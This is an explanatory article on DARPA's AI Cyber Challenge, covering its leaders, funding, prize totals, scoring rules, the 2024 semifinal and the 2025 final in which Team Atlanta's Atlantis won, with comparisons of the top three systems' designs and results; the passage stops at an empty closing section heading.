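# DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: its leaders, partners, winners and results

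## Who created, led and paid for the contest

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a US government prize contest for software that finds and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. It opened in August 2023 and ended in August 2025, when Team Atlanta, a group of university and Samsung researchers, won the final. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research and development agency of the US Department of Defense, created and ran the contest. In March 2024 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), DARPA's counterpart in the Department of Health and Human Services, joined as a partner. At both agencies, program managers run research programs that outside teams carry out.

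### What the contest asked machines to do

AIxCC dealt with open-source software, meaning programs whose source code anyone may read, use and change. Volunteers maintain much of it, and banks, hospitals and utilities depend on it. At the launch, DARPA (2023) cited a Linux Foundation estimate that open-source code is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, in products from phones and cars to electrical grids. A year later Omkhar Arasaratnam, general manager of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), told The Record, in *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition*, that it underpins over 90% of commercial software. Both numbers come from organizations that support open source, and they measure slightly different things, but few dispute that open-source code is widely used. Open source also suited a contest because the code is public, as Woeste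 mentions in *Hack to the Future*. Organizers could copy a real project, plant flaws in the copy and hand it to every team.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to crash a program, take it over or steal data from it. A patch is a change to the source code meant to remove the flaw without breaking the program. Patching is slow, especially where money is short. Jennifer Roberts, director of ARPA-H's Resilient Systems Office, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* that the health care sector takes an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability. Some of that delay is presumably the wait to install patches that already exist, which writing patches faster would not shorten.

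A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is a program that finds and repairs vulnerabilities on its own. In AIxCC, it usually received a project's source code along with harnesses, which are small programs that feed test inputs to one part of a larger program. The older way to search for vulnerabilities is fuzzing, in which the system runs the code on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. An input that reproducibly triggers a flaw is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), because anyone can rerun it to confirm the flaw. The system then has to write a patch that stops the PoV from working and leaves the rest of the program as it was.

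Large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text and code, gave the teams a second way to search. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final whose author list overlaps with Team Atlanta's, describes two uses. Six of the seven finalists had LLMs write starting inputs for their fuzzers, usually as short Python scripts that produce the inputs. Five finalists also used LLM-based agents to construct PoVs directly, in most cases after other tools and models had flagged suspicious code.

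DARPA had run an earlier contest for such systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, in which machines found, exploited and patched flaws in binaries, which are programs already compiled into machine code. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA used for the contest, and the machines analyzed and attacked one another's software. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), Team Atlanta's technical report, calls the earlier contest a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture. AIxCC gave the systems the source code of real C and Java projects. Each system worked alone on the organizers' copies, so teams did not score by attacking rivals.

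The switch to source code mattered for the use of AI because LLMs learn from source code. It also meant that a working system might be useful outside the contest with little conversion, unlike a system built for DECREE. Some people took part in both the Cyber Grand Challenge and AIxCC. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, the team that came third in AIxCC, said in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) that he had been on the team that won the earlier contest.

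### Perri Adams and the case for a contest

Perri Adams conceived and designed AIxCC, according to MeriTalk's report on the launch. She had become a program manager in DARPA's Information Innovation Office in June 2022, after working as a technical advisor at the agency and, earlier, for government customers at Boeing and Two Six Technologies (DARPA, *Perri Adams*). She also helped organize the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. In capture the flag, teams score points by solving security puzzles and breaking into software.

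Adams announced the contest on August 9, 2023, at Black Hat, another Las Vegas security conference. She argued that software was spreading through infrastructure, that every new program gave attackers another target, and that defenders lacked tools that could cover so much code. She thought recent gains in AI might supply those tools, but said in Dark Reading's *DARPA Launches 2-Year Contest to Build AI Tools to Fix Vulnerabilities* (2023) that it would take a "forcing function" to bring together leading people in AI and in cybersecurity. On the launch call, DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, compared AIxCC to the agency's Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles, which he credited with starting the self-driving field. He said that prizes work well for groups other than traditional defense contractors.

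Adams told a webinar on September 14, 2023, that LLMs had found vulnerabilities in code in some cases, but that "they do have limitations" and significant progress was still needed, MeriTalk reported. She saw the task as combining the new models with traditional computer science. Michael Sellitto, then interim head of policy and societal impact at Anthropic, sounded more confident at the launch. He told Dark Reading that AI was "not that far away" from being good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities, given a focused effort.

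Adams was also running Intelligent Generation of Tools for Security (INGOTS), a program to build a pipeline in which people and computers worked together on severe flaws that an attacker could chain into one attack. AIxCC removed people from the process, but it did not assume that an LLM could do the job alone. At the 2024 semifinal Adams told CyberScoop that AI could be "a revolutionary add-on to existing program analysis methods", meaning fuzzing and other conventional techniques for examining code. A win for a hybrid system is therefore consistent with what she expected, and is not a disappointment for AI.

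DARPA wanted a contest whose success was uncertain. Andrew Carney, who took over from Adams, later said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* that skepticism from informed experts is a good sign for a DARPA challenge. He said that even some teams that reached the final doubted the idea while they were competing. The arrival of consumer LLMs was part of the motive for the contest, according to GovExec's *DARPA edges closer to using AI to expose cyber vulnerabilities* (2024). In the same article, DARPA's director, Stefanie Tompkins, said that the agency shared the general concern about the risks of generative AI.

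### The handover to Andrew Carney

Carney had a background much like Adams's. He had worked on reverse engineering and automated program repair as a technical advisor and contractor at DARPA, played in and organized capture-the-flag contests, and then joined the cybersecurity research group of the bank HSBC. He left HSBC for ARPA-H in July 2023, according to ARPA-H's *Andrew Carney*, a month before AIxCC opened.

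DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) still listed Adams as program manager on December 14, 2023. By July 17, 2024, DARPA (2024) gave Carney that title and described Adams as special assistant to the director. Carney probably took over in the later part of that period, because he was on ARPA-H's staff and ARPA-H joined only on March 21. The headline of Ong (2024), *ARPA-H’s Andrew Carney*, shows that he was urging people to enter by April 26, but it identifies him only with ARPA-H. An undated RSA Conference speaker biography, *Perri Adams*, gives Adams her new title but also describes her as overseeing AIxCC, so either the roles overlapped for a while or the text was out of date.

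Adams was still involved in the contest in August 2024, when she and Carney presented the semifinal results together. The program for that session, *AIxCC Closing Ceremonies* (Adams and Carney, 2024), lists Carney as a program manager at both agencies. He stayed in charge through the final. As special assistant, Adams advised DARPA and other parts of the government on AI and cybersecurity. She has since become a fellow at Dartmouth's Institute for Security Technology Studies and an adjunct professor at Johns Hopkins, according to a biography from the NDSS Symposium, a security research conference.

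Both DARPA and ARPA-H changed leaders before the contest ended. Tompkins directed DARPA when ARPA-H joined and during the semifinal. McHenry, her deputy at the launch, was acting director by spring 2025, when he spoke at the conference covered in CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025). Stephen Winchell was director by the August 2025 final. Renee Wegrzyn brought ARPA-H into the contest as its director, and Jason Roos was its acting director when the contest ended. Kathleen Fisher headed the Information Innovation Office, the DARPA office responsible for AIxCC, during both the semifinal and the final. Roberts ran the ARPA-H office that employed Carney.

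The contest began under President Biden and continued under the next administration. The White House presented AIxCC in August 2023 as part of Biden's AI policy, a month after seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to manage the technology's risks. Two years later, Jim O'Neill, the new administration's deputy health secretary, stood on stage with the winners.

### ARPA-H's reasons for joining

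When DARPA (2024) announced that ARPA-H was joining the contest, it cited an investigation that the federal health department had opened earlier that month into the cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments. Wegrzyn said off-the-shelf tools "aren't cutting it" against new threats. Her agency was to make sure the contest covered flaws relevant to health care, and it committed $20 million to reward top teams and help move their technology into medical devices, hospital IT and biotech equipment.

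ARPA-H was involved shortly before the partnership became public. It was among the agencies that supplied judges for a preliminary round for small businesses, and DARPA (2024) named the winners of that round ten days before the partnership was announced.

### What the companies and OpenSSF gave

Four AI companies backed the contest from its first day: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. For the semifinal, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $5,000 in LLM credits, and Microsoft provided credits for Azure, its cloud service. Their donations for the final were larger, but published accounts of the amounts look inconsistent. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000, or $50,000 to each of the seven finalists, for a total of $150,000 per team. Zhang and colleagues report $50,000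 in LLM credits per team.

Kim and colleagues list both amounts, which don't conflict because they belong to separate budgets. The donations paid for development. While building its system, each team had $50,000 to spend from each of the three companies, plus $100,000 in Azure computing, and could exceed the LLM allowance at its own expense. The budget for the scored round capped each team at $50,000 for LLM use across all providers and $85,000 for Azure. The figures are easy to confuse because seven caps of $50,000 also add up to $350,000.

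The seven teams spent $82,000 on LLMs in the final, less than a quarter of their combined limit, according to the organizers' slides from that round, DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. For at least one team, limits on usage per minute were a tighter constraint than money. Kim and colleagues found Anthropic's standard limits too low for a system that had to work on several projects at once, and the organizers negotiated an increase of more than fourfold.

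The companies also contributed people. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave technical support, and Microsoft's experts advised organizers and competitors throughout. DARPA announced in December 2023 that the four companies would also help design the challenges, the software projects on which the systems would compete. Competitors would therefore be tested partly on problems that their own suppliers had helped design. The contest ranked teams, which could mix models as they liked. The arrangement would have been a concern if the contest had ranked the companies' models against each other.

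OpenSSF, a project of the Linux Foundation, served as challenge advisor. Its role was to help DARPA build challenges that resembled real, publicly recorded vulnerabilities in real projects, and to ensure that the resulting tools would be useful to open-source maintainers. The second task was arguably more important, because the tools were meant to go to volunteers. In the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023), OpenSSF's general manager made the case in terms of supply chains, saying that open source is a core part of national infrastructure and that securing it is therefore in everyone's interest.

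### The prize money

At the launch, DARPA offered $18.5 million in prizes, with five semifinal awards of $2 million each and $8.5 million for the top three teams in the final. MeriTalk described the prizes as fully funded by DARPA, and the White House rounded the total up to "almost $20 million". DARPA offered another $7 million so that small businesses could afford to take part, with up to $1 million for each of seven firms.

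DARPA first planned to pay the small businesses through a federal research funding program, outside the prize pool. In December 2023 it turned that money into prizes and raised the number of semifinal awards from five to seven, which added $4 million. The new prize total was $29.5 million, which equals the sum of the awards DARPA announced.

| Stage | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Track, March 2024 | 7 of $1 million | $7 million |
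| Semifinal, August 2024 | 7 of $2 million | $14 million |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $8.5 million |
| All stages | | $29.5 million |

Four of the seven small businesses reached the final: Trail of Bits, Shellphish, Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug. Team Atlanta, which was not one of the seven, won $6 million over the whole contest. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, won the same total, including an extra $1 million it received at the start.

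It is unclear how ARPA-H's $20 million relates to the $29.5 million total. DARPA called the money "additional" and said that it expanded the prize pool. Yet the total dates from three months before ARPA-H joined, and DARPA (2024) repeated the same figure in August, five months after. The most likely explanation is that ARPA-H used part of its money to fund prizes that DARPA had already promised and kept the rest for moving the technology into use. Neither agency gave the split when announcing the partnership. Adding $20 million to $29.5 million would almost certainly count some money twice.

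Woeste, writing on OpenSSF's site, puts the prize pot at $30.5 million but gives no breakdown. The individual awards add up to $29.5 million, so that figure is safer to use. The $1.4 million follow-up prize that the agencies announced at the final does not explain the difference, since adding it would bring the total to $30.9 million.

These prize totals exclude the cost of building the challenges, running the infrastructure and checking the results, so none of them is the full cost of the contest. Zhang and colleagues count more than 100 organizations that collaborated on AIxCC.

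To accept the semifinal prize money and go on to the final, a team had to agree to release its competition system afterward as open-source software. The license had to be approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

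## How the systems were tested and scored, and the 2024 semifinal

To compare the systems fairly, DARPA needed realistic code with flaws in known locations, so the organizers put new flaws into their copies of real open-source projects. Well-known flaws would have been a poor test because an LLM's training data might have included descriptions of them and their fixes.

### How the organizers built a challenge

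A challenge consisted of the altered copy, one or more harnesses, and the tools to build and run the code. The inserted flaws are called synthetic vulnerabilities. Before the final, DARPA (2025) promised that the organizers would keep them out of the public code. Zhang and colleagues say the organizers wrote most of the final's flaws by hand, taking inspiration from older, publicly known bugs, and that this kept the flaws out of the models' training data.

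That probably holds for the exact code, but less so for the type of mistake. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) allowed just under a third of the inserted flaws to come from existing vulnerabilities. As the final's scored round began, Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* described the flaws as often "actual historic vulnerabilities" that the organizers had put back. Zhang and colleagues are more reliable on this point because they had the full challenge code, but an LLM may still recognize a new flaw modeled on an old bug. At least three flaws in the final were also less realistic than others. They were backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in a capture-the-flag puzzle, and a system only had to delete them.

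A flaw counted as a vulnerability in the final if it made the program crash on an input sent through a harness. Many such crashes come from sanitizers, which are tools built into a test version of a program to stop it when it does something unsafe, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. Flaws that no harness could reach earned no points. The scored challenges therefore did not include writing harnesses, which a team testing an unfamiliar project may have to do first.

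Nobody could help a system once a round had started. In the semifinal the systems had no internet access, and their LLM requests went through a server that the organizers controlled. In the final, under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), teams lost access to their cloud accounts when the round opened. The systems could then reach only the contest server, approved LLM services and whatever they needed to build the projects. DARPA also warned teams not to search the code for signs that the organizers had written parts of it, since that would mean finding a flaw without understanding it.

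### The 2024 semifinal

The semifinal used five projects: Jenkins, which automates building and testing software; the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system; the web server Nginx; the database engine SQLite; and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. Each came with a shortened change history. The first entry contained most of the code, and only the organizers' later changes were in scope. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit a PoV, identify the change that introduced the flaw, and name the sanitizer that would detect it.

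Every system ran on an identical cluster of three machines with 64 virtual processors each. For each project, a system had only four hours and a $100 budget for LLM use, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025).

Carney later reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the systems together found 22 of 59 synthetic vulnerabilities (37%) and patched 15 (25%), taking two hours per patch on average. Eleven of the patches were for C code and four for Java. DARPA announced that the systems found flaws in all five projects and patched flaws in four. These totals combine every entrant's results, so no single system found or patched more.

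The systems also found one bug in SQLite that the organizers had not planted. Trail of Bits credits it to Team Atlanta's system and describes it as a null dereference, in which a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing. The discovery was early evidence that the methods could work outside the contest's own test material.

The systems missed some flaws more because of software errors than weak analysis. lkmidas, a core member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, writes in *Two-year Recap* that the team's system scored nothing on one or two projects because it hit untested errors while building them. The same system was the only one to find a flaw in the Linux kernel.

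Seven teams advanced, each with $2 million and the obligation to release its code after the final. Zhang and colleagues classify them by background:

| Finalist | System | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | Academic |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | Academic |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | Industry |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | Academic |
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | Mixed |
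| Theori | RoboDuck | Industry |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | Industry |

According to DARPA's results dashboard, a team had to find more than one vulnerability, across more than one class of flaw, to reach the top seven. This minimum is low, but it does not show how many vulnerabilities any team found.

### How many teams entered

Published counts of the entrants range from 39 to 90. Trail of Bits says it placed in the top seven of 39 teams, which fits DARPA's count of "nearly 40" submitted systems. Zhang and colleagues count 42 competing teams. CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* says the finalists came from a field of 90.

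None of these sources explains the differences, but they probably counted different stages: 90 registrations, 42 teams still taking part near the semifinal, and 39 teams whose systems ran. Under DARPA's (2023) rules, teams outside the small-business track could register with a five-page technical plan, and many may never have finished a system. About 40 is the right figure to compare with the semifinal results.

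### What changed for the final

In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw that it had itself proved. Zhang and colleagues explain that this hurt systems that wrote good patches but were poor at finding flaws. In the final, a team could score with a patch without submitting its own PoV, as long as the patch fixed a flaw that another team or the organizers had proved.

Patches also had to pass a harder test, which required them to stop every known PoV for the flaw, including those from rival teams. In an example in DARPA's guide, three teams and the organizers have five different inputs that trigger one flaw, and a patch must stop all five. A patch that blocks only the input its own system found would probably fail. Trail of Bits expected the change to push teams toward fixing the root cause.

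The organizers took the final's projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Preparing each semifinal project had taken a lot of engineering, whereas OSS-Fuzz projects already had harnesses and a standard build process. The organizers listed projects that mattered to infrastructure and health care, then worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to add some that the service did not yet cover. The common format also gave teams material to practice on, and 42-b3yond-6ug collected more than 200 known bugs from over 80 projects, though not all were usable. The final covered more projects than the semifinal but no longer included the Linux kernel, one of the most important.

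The final also had two kinds of challenge. In a full scan, the system searched a whole project. In a delta scan, it received a project and a proposed change, and only flaws that the change introduced or exposed counted. This resembles a maintainer's review of new code before accepting it. Zhang and colleagues count 16 full scans and 32 delta scans among the scored challenges. Eight of the 48 had no inserted flaw, so any vulnerability found in them would have to be naturally occurring.

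With only seven teams to manage, DARPA let them run their own systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud and decide how to spend the computing budget. It also allowed custom AI models, provided that the organizers could approve and reproduce them. DARPA had banned them in the semifinal to learn what the partner companies' general-purpose models could do.

DARPA added three unscored practice rounds in April, May and June 2025, before the scored round opened on June 26. The first had two challenges, and 15 to 30 were planned for the second. The rounds exposed problems that small tests had missed. In the first, 42-b3yond-6ug's main fuzzers stopped halfway because their collection of test inputs had grown too large to compress and unpack in time. In the second, its system hit limits on LLM use. Zhang and colleagues credit the practice rounds with preventing failures in the final, although some systems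 still stopped partway through it. The rounds also created extra work, and lkmidas says the team often needed a day or two to adjust to changes in the rules and contest software.

### Points in the final

A system could earn points from four kinds of submission. Besides PoVs and patches, it could judge SARIF reports, which are bug warnings in a standard file format. The organizers sent out 13 of these during the final, of which eight described real flaws and five were false. A system could also submit a bundle, which links the PoV, patch and SARIF report that belong to the same vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues give these ranges:

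| Submission | What earned the points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | An input that reliably crashed the program | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A fix that stopped all known PoVs for a flaw and passed the functional tests | 3 to 6 |
| SARIF judgment | A correct verdict on whether the report was true | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Correct links between submissions about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three lost value at a steady rate, from full points for an immediate submission to half at the deadline. Delta scans lasted 6 hours and full scans 12. A patch submitted three hours into a delta scan earned 75% of its 6 points, or 4.5. For SARIF judgments, the clock started when the organizers sent the report.

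A correct bundle earned half the combined value of its PoV and patch, plus 3 points if it also linked both to the right SARIF report. A wrong link turned the reward into a penalty. The maximum penalty is less clear than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues give it as 7 points, but DARPA's guide sets the SARIF part of the bundle to zero when any link is wrong, which would make the maximum 4 points.

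An accuracy multiplier then applied to the total for each challenge. If *r* is the share of counted submissions that were accurate, the multiplier is:

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

The fourth power makes the penalty tiny at first and severe later. At 90% accuracy, a system lost about 0.01% of its points.

Extra PoVs for the same flaw did not affect accuracy, because they helped the organizers test patches. Patches that built correctly but failed the functional tests did not affect it either, since programmers routinely revise a patch after a failed test. Duplicate patches, patches that fixed nothing, and PoVs that did not reproduce a crash counted as inaccurate.

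### A worked example

Suppose a challenge contains one vulnerability and the organizers have sent out a true SARIF report about it. A system that submits everything at once and links it correctly earns 2 points for the PoV, 6 for the patch and 1 for the SARIF judgment. The bundle adds 7 points, made up of half the PoV and patch points (4) plus 3 for the SARIF links. The total is 2 + 6 + 1 + 7 = 16 points.

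Few vulnerabilities could earn 16 points, because only eight SARIF reports described real flaws and the maximum without one was 12. Most points also shrank with time, and no system could find and fix a flaw instantly. If the same four submissions arrived just before the deadline, they would earn 1 + 3 + 0.5 + 5, or 9.5 points. That is more than half of 16 because the 3 points for SARIF links did not shrink.

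Now suppose the system made four inaccurate submissions alongside the four accurate ones that would otherwise earn the full 16 points. Its accuracy is 50%, so the multiplier is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375 and the score falls to 15. With six inaccurate submissions, accuracy is 40%, the multiplier is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.8704, and the score is about 13.9. With twelve, accuracy is 25% and the score is about 10.9. The multiplier applied to each challenge separately, so these mistakes would not affect the system's score on other challenges.

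### The behavior that the rules rewarded

Patches earned the most points. A prompt proof of vulnerability (PoV) alone was worth 2 points, but adding a prompt patch and linking the two brought the total to 12. Speed mattered less than patching, since a correct patch submitted at the last minute still earned 3 points, more than any PoV could earn on its own.

The rules also penalized a few wrong guesses only lightly. Suppose a system had earned 12 points on a challenge from a PoV, a patch and a bundle, all accurate. One failed patch would lower its accuracy to 75% but reduce its score by less than 0.05 points. A successful patch for a second flaw would add at least 3 points, so even a guess with a 2% chance of success would be worth making. DARPA intended the accuracy multiplier to deter brute force, but it did so only once failures had accumulated. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organizers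 were deliberately lenient because they wanted teams to experiment.

Extra PoVs could also defeat rivals' patches and lower those rivals' accuracy, as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out. But only a team's last PoV for a given flaw earned points, so a team that kept sending new ones reduced its own time bonus. In practice, all seven finalists tried to filter out duplicates and submitted each new PoV as soon as they could.

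Duplicate patches were riskier, and lkmidas complains of "gamesmanship" in avoiding the penalty. After the final rules on duplicates came out, 42-b3yond-6ug added two components to test its patches against one another and choose which to submit. The team finished the components close to the deadline and had little time to test them.

The scoring was weakest at judging whether a patch was correct. Under the scoring formula, a patch only had to follow the rules, stop the known PoVs and pass the functional tests. A semantically incorrect patch passes those checks but leaves the flaw in place or changes the program's intended behavior. The organizers planned to review patches after the round, but such a patch could earn full points if the reviewers missed it.

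## The 2025 final and the three winning systems

In the scored round, the seven systems had about 143 hours to work, without human help, on 53 challenge projects from 28 code repositories. Five projects came without a harness and earned no points, leaving 48 scored challenges. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing, in addition to its LLM budget. The organizers released the projects in seven phases, and Kim and colleagues report that a system could have up to eight open at once. Each system therefore had to build, search and repair several large programs in parallel.

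Together the systems found 54 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 43, according to DARPA. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal, and this time did about as well on Java as on C.

### The corrected totals

At the award ceremony on August 8, 2025, Carney's slides gave the number of known vulnerabilities as 70, which made the same results 77% found and 61% patched. The competition's administrator later reviewed the count and lowered it to 63, and DARPA corrected its announcement to 86% and 68%. Early news reports give the old percentages, and Kim and colleagues still used 70 in September 2025.

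DARPA's corrected text wrongly describes the 68% patch rate as a share "of the vulnerabilities identified". The systems patched 43 of the 63 inserted flaws, which is 68% of the total and 80% of the 54 they found.

These totals combine the work of seven systems. The best single system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, proved 43 vulnerabilities by Kim and colleagues' count. All the teams together also patched 43 flaws, but the match is a coincidence.

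### Team Atlanta's Atlantis

Team Atlanta brought together the Georgia Institute of Technology, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Its technical report has 46 authors. The team built Atlantis as a set of separate systems that shared as little as possible.

For each challenge, a manager program compiled the code, divided up the budget and started two bug finders. Atlantis-Multilang ran on every project, alongside either Atlantis-C or Atlantis-Java. The team deliberately gave them different designs so that if one approach failed on a project, the other could carry on. Atlantis-C inserted a lot of tracking code into a program during compilation, which helps a fuzzer measure its progress but can break the build. Multilang mostly avoided changing the build and relied more on LLMs, which wrote test inputs and worked out what input format a harness expected.

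When a finder produced an input that crashed the program, the manager reran it in a copy of the organizers' environment. In a delta scan, it also checked that the input did not crash the old version of the code. It then compared the chain of function calls behind the crash with those of earlier crashes, discarded duplicates, submitted the PoV and requested a patch.

Eight patching agents could handle that request. The team built six of them, and the other two were existing coding tools, Aider and SWE-agent. Some agents followed fixed steps, while others searched the code freely. One component used a Llama model that the team had trained to fetch the relevant code. Atlantis stopped as soon as any agent had a valid patch. It tested the patch against the other known PoVs, then submitted it and linked it to the PoV in a bundle, which it updated as it found better matches.

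Atlantis could also write patches for suspected flaws it had not proved. Team Atlanta writes that, after long debate, it turned this feature off for the final because wrong patches would lower its accuracy.

Kim and colleagues' logs contain 118 PoVs that passed the organizers' automatic check, and Multilang produced 84 of them (71%). That share is approximate because the logs are incomplete and some of these PoVs were duplicates. Multilang also had the largest LLM budget and ran on both languages. Still, Multilang interfered least with the build and seems to have produced most of the PoVs.

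The team had good reason to worry about reliability, because hours before the submission deadline it found a rule in its own code that could have blocked every patch. The rule prevented Atlantis from patching harnesses, which the system recognized by the letters "fuzz" in a file's path. The organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names used for testing, but no project in the scored round had such a name.

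### Trail of Bits' Buttercup

Trail of Bits is a security company in New York. According to DARPA (2025), its core team had 10 engineers. The team broke the task into fixed workflows and used LLMs only where conventional tools fell short. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team deliberately bet that mid-priced models would be enough if each step was small and well defined. It therefore avoided the expensive "reasoning" models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer. Buttercup's most-used models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1.

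Buttercup began its search with standard fuzzers, libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java. LLMs supplied inputs at the start and again when the fuzzers could not reach part of the code. A separate agent tried to construct PoVs directly. Unlike most rival systems, Buttercup did not first list suspected bugs for this agent to work through.

Four agents then handled the repair in sequence. The first looked for the root cause, using up to 15 different PoVs for each sanitizer. The second chose a strategy for the fix, and the third wrote the patch. The fourth analyzed any failure and sent corrections back to the earlier steps. Whenever a new PoV arrived, Buttercup recalculated the smallest set of patches that covered every known PoV, which helped it avoid duplicates, and immediately submitted the result. Like Atlantis, it never submitted a patch without a PoV.

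Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19, according to Trail of Bits (2025). One of its patches was more than 300 lines long, the longest in the final, and another successful patch changed a single line.

### Theori's RoboDuck and the other finalists

Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, gave LLMs the most independence of the three winners. It built its system, RoboDuck, around bug candidates, places in the code that might contain a flaw. LLMs and Infer, a tool that examines code without running it, produced thousands of candidates, which an LLM agent then sorted. To keep costs low, the agent could use the probability that a model assigned to its own answer as a rough measure of confidence.

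For a promising candidate, one agent looked for an input that would reach the suspect line, and another tried to turn that input into one that crashed the program. The agents could run the program in a debugger and see which lines an input had executed. Theori (2025) says RoboDuck was the only finalist that could produce PoVs from start to finish without fuzzing or related techniques. That may be too strong, since Trail of Bits estimated from interviews that another finalist, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, got about 90% of its PoVs directly from LLMs. RoboDuck also ran fuzzers, using the agents' failed attempts as starting inputs.

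A patching agent then wrote a fix and could query a second agent about the code. RoboDuck also patched candidate vulnerabilities that it had never managed to trigger. It waited at least 45 minutes before submitting such a patch, and did so only if its earlier patches had been doing well. Trail of Bits understood the limit on speculative patches to be two for each patch backed by a PoV.

Among the other four teams, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain had AI write over 90% of its code, and Shellphish built a system that coordinated 53 components. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and finished with 9.6 points.

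### Why the teams finished in that order

The official scoreboard in Carney's slides lists the points in each category before the accuracy multiplier. The penalty below is the difference between the sum of those points and the final score.

| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoVs | 79.7 | 52.5 | 58.1 |
| Patches | 171.1 | 101.2 | 110.3 |
| SARIF judgments | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
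| Bundles | 136.4 | 65.3 | 53.6 |
| Total before penalty | 393.2 | 220.0 | 227.0 |
| Accuracy penalty | −0.4 | −0.6 | −16.3 |
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |

Team Atlanta won mostly because its system, Atlantis, kept running. Zhang and colleagues, who had the organizers' full database, found that Atlantis kept scoring through all seven phases. Buttercup was competitive early but earned few points after the third phase, and RoboDuck earned few after the fourth.

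The likely trigger was Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, which appeared in the third phase. Its 47 harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each once compiled, or roughly a terabyte in all, which could crash a system that did not manage its disk space. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, because teams chose what activity data to upload. Wireshark contained 12 of the 63 inserted flaws, so a system that could not handle it lost many possible points. Most of these flaws were easy to trigger, and the organizers wrote in their notes that they inserted them to test patching and the handling of duplicates.

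Zhang and colleagues are not neutral. Members of Team Atlanta led the study and wrote most of it, with co-authors from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, Lacrosse and Kudu Dynamics, the company that organized the competition. ARPA-H and a gift from Team Atlanta funded the work. Trail of Bits and Theori supplied information but have no authors on it. The explanation that Team Atlanta had the most reliable system while its rivals' systems crashed suits Team Atlanta. However, the study also includes findings that one would not expect in a self-serving account. It reports that Atlantis failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents that held seven of the inserted flaws, and it attributes much of Atlantis's lead to flaws that other teams should have been able to handle.

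Theori lost second place on accuracy. It was 7.0 points ahead of Trail of Bits before the penalty and 8.7 behind after it, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money. Zhang and colleagues give these figures for patches, leaving out duplicates:

| | Patches counted | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% |

Team Atlanta submitted 31 correct patches, Theori 20 and Trail of Bits 19. Theori's RoboDuck produced about as many correct patches as Trail of Bits' Buttercup, but it also submitted 43 wrong ones.

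Team Atlanta treats Theori's low accuracy as a consequence of patching without PoVs, and credits RoboDuck with three correct patches of that kind. Zhang and colleagues found that the wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, and think this was probably because RoboDuck generated patches in parallel without checking well enough for duplicates. Their explanation seems better because it is based on the actual submissions. If it is right, Theori might have kept second place by filtering its patches better, while still submitting patches without PoVs. Team Atlanta's post also overstates the penalty, giving a loss of 9.6% because it applies the multiplier to Theori's overall accuracy. The rules applied the multiplier to each challenge separately, and the actual loss was 7.2%.

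Team Atlanta spent $103,300 on computing and LLMs in the scored round, Trail of Bits spent $39,600, and Theori spent $31,800. Team Atlanta also spent the most per point, at $263, compared with $181 for Trail of Bits and $151 for Theori. Kim and colleagues see a clear correlation between resources and results. But a system that stops running also stops spending, so some of the correlation probably comes from reliability.

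### What simpler tools could do

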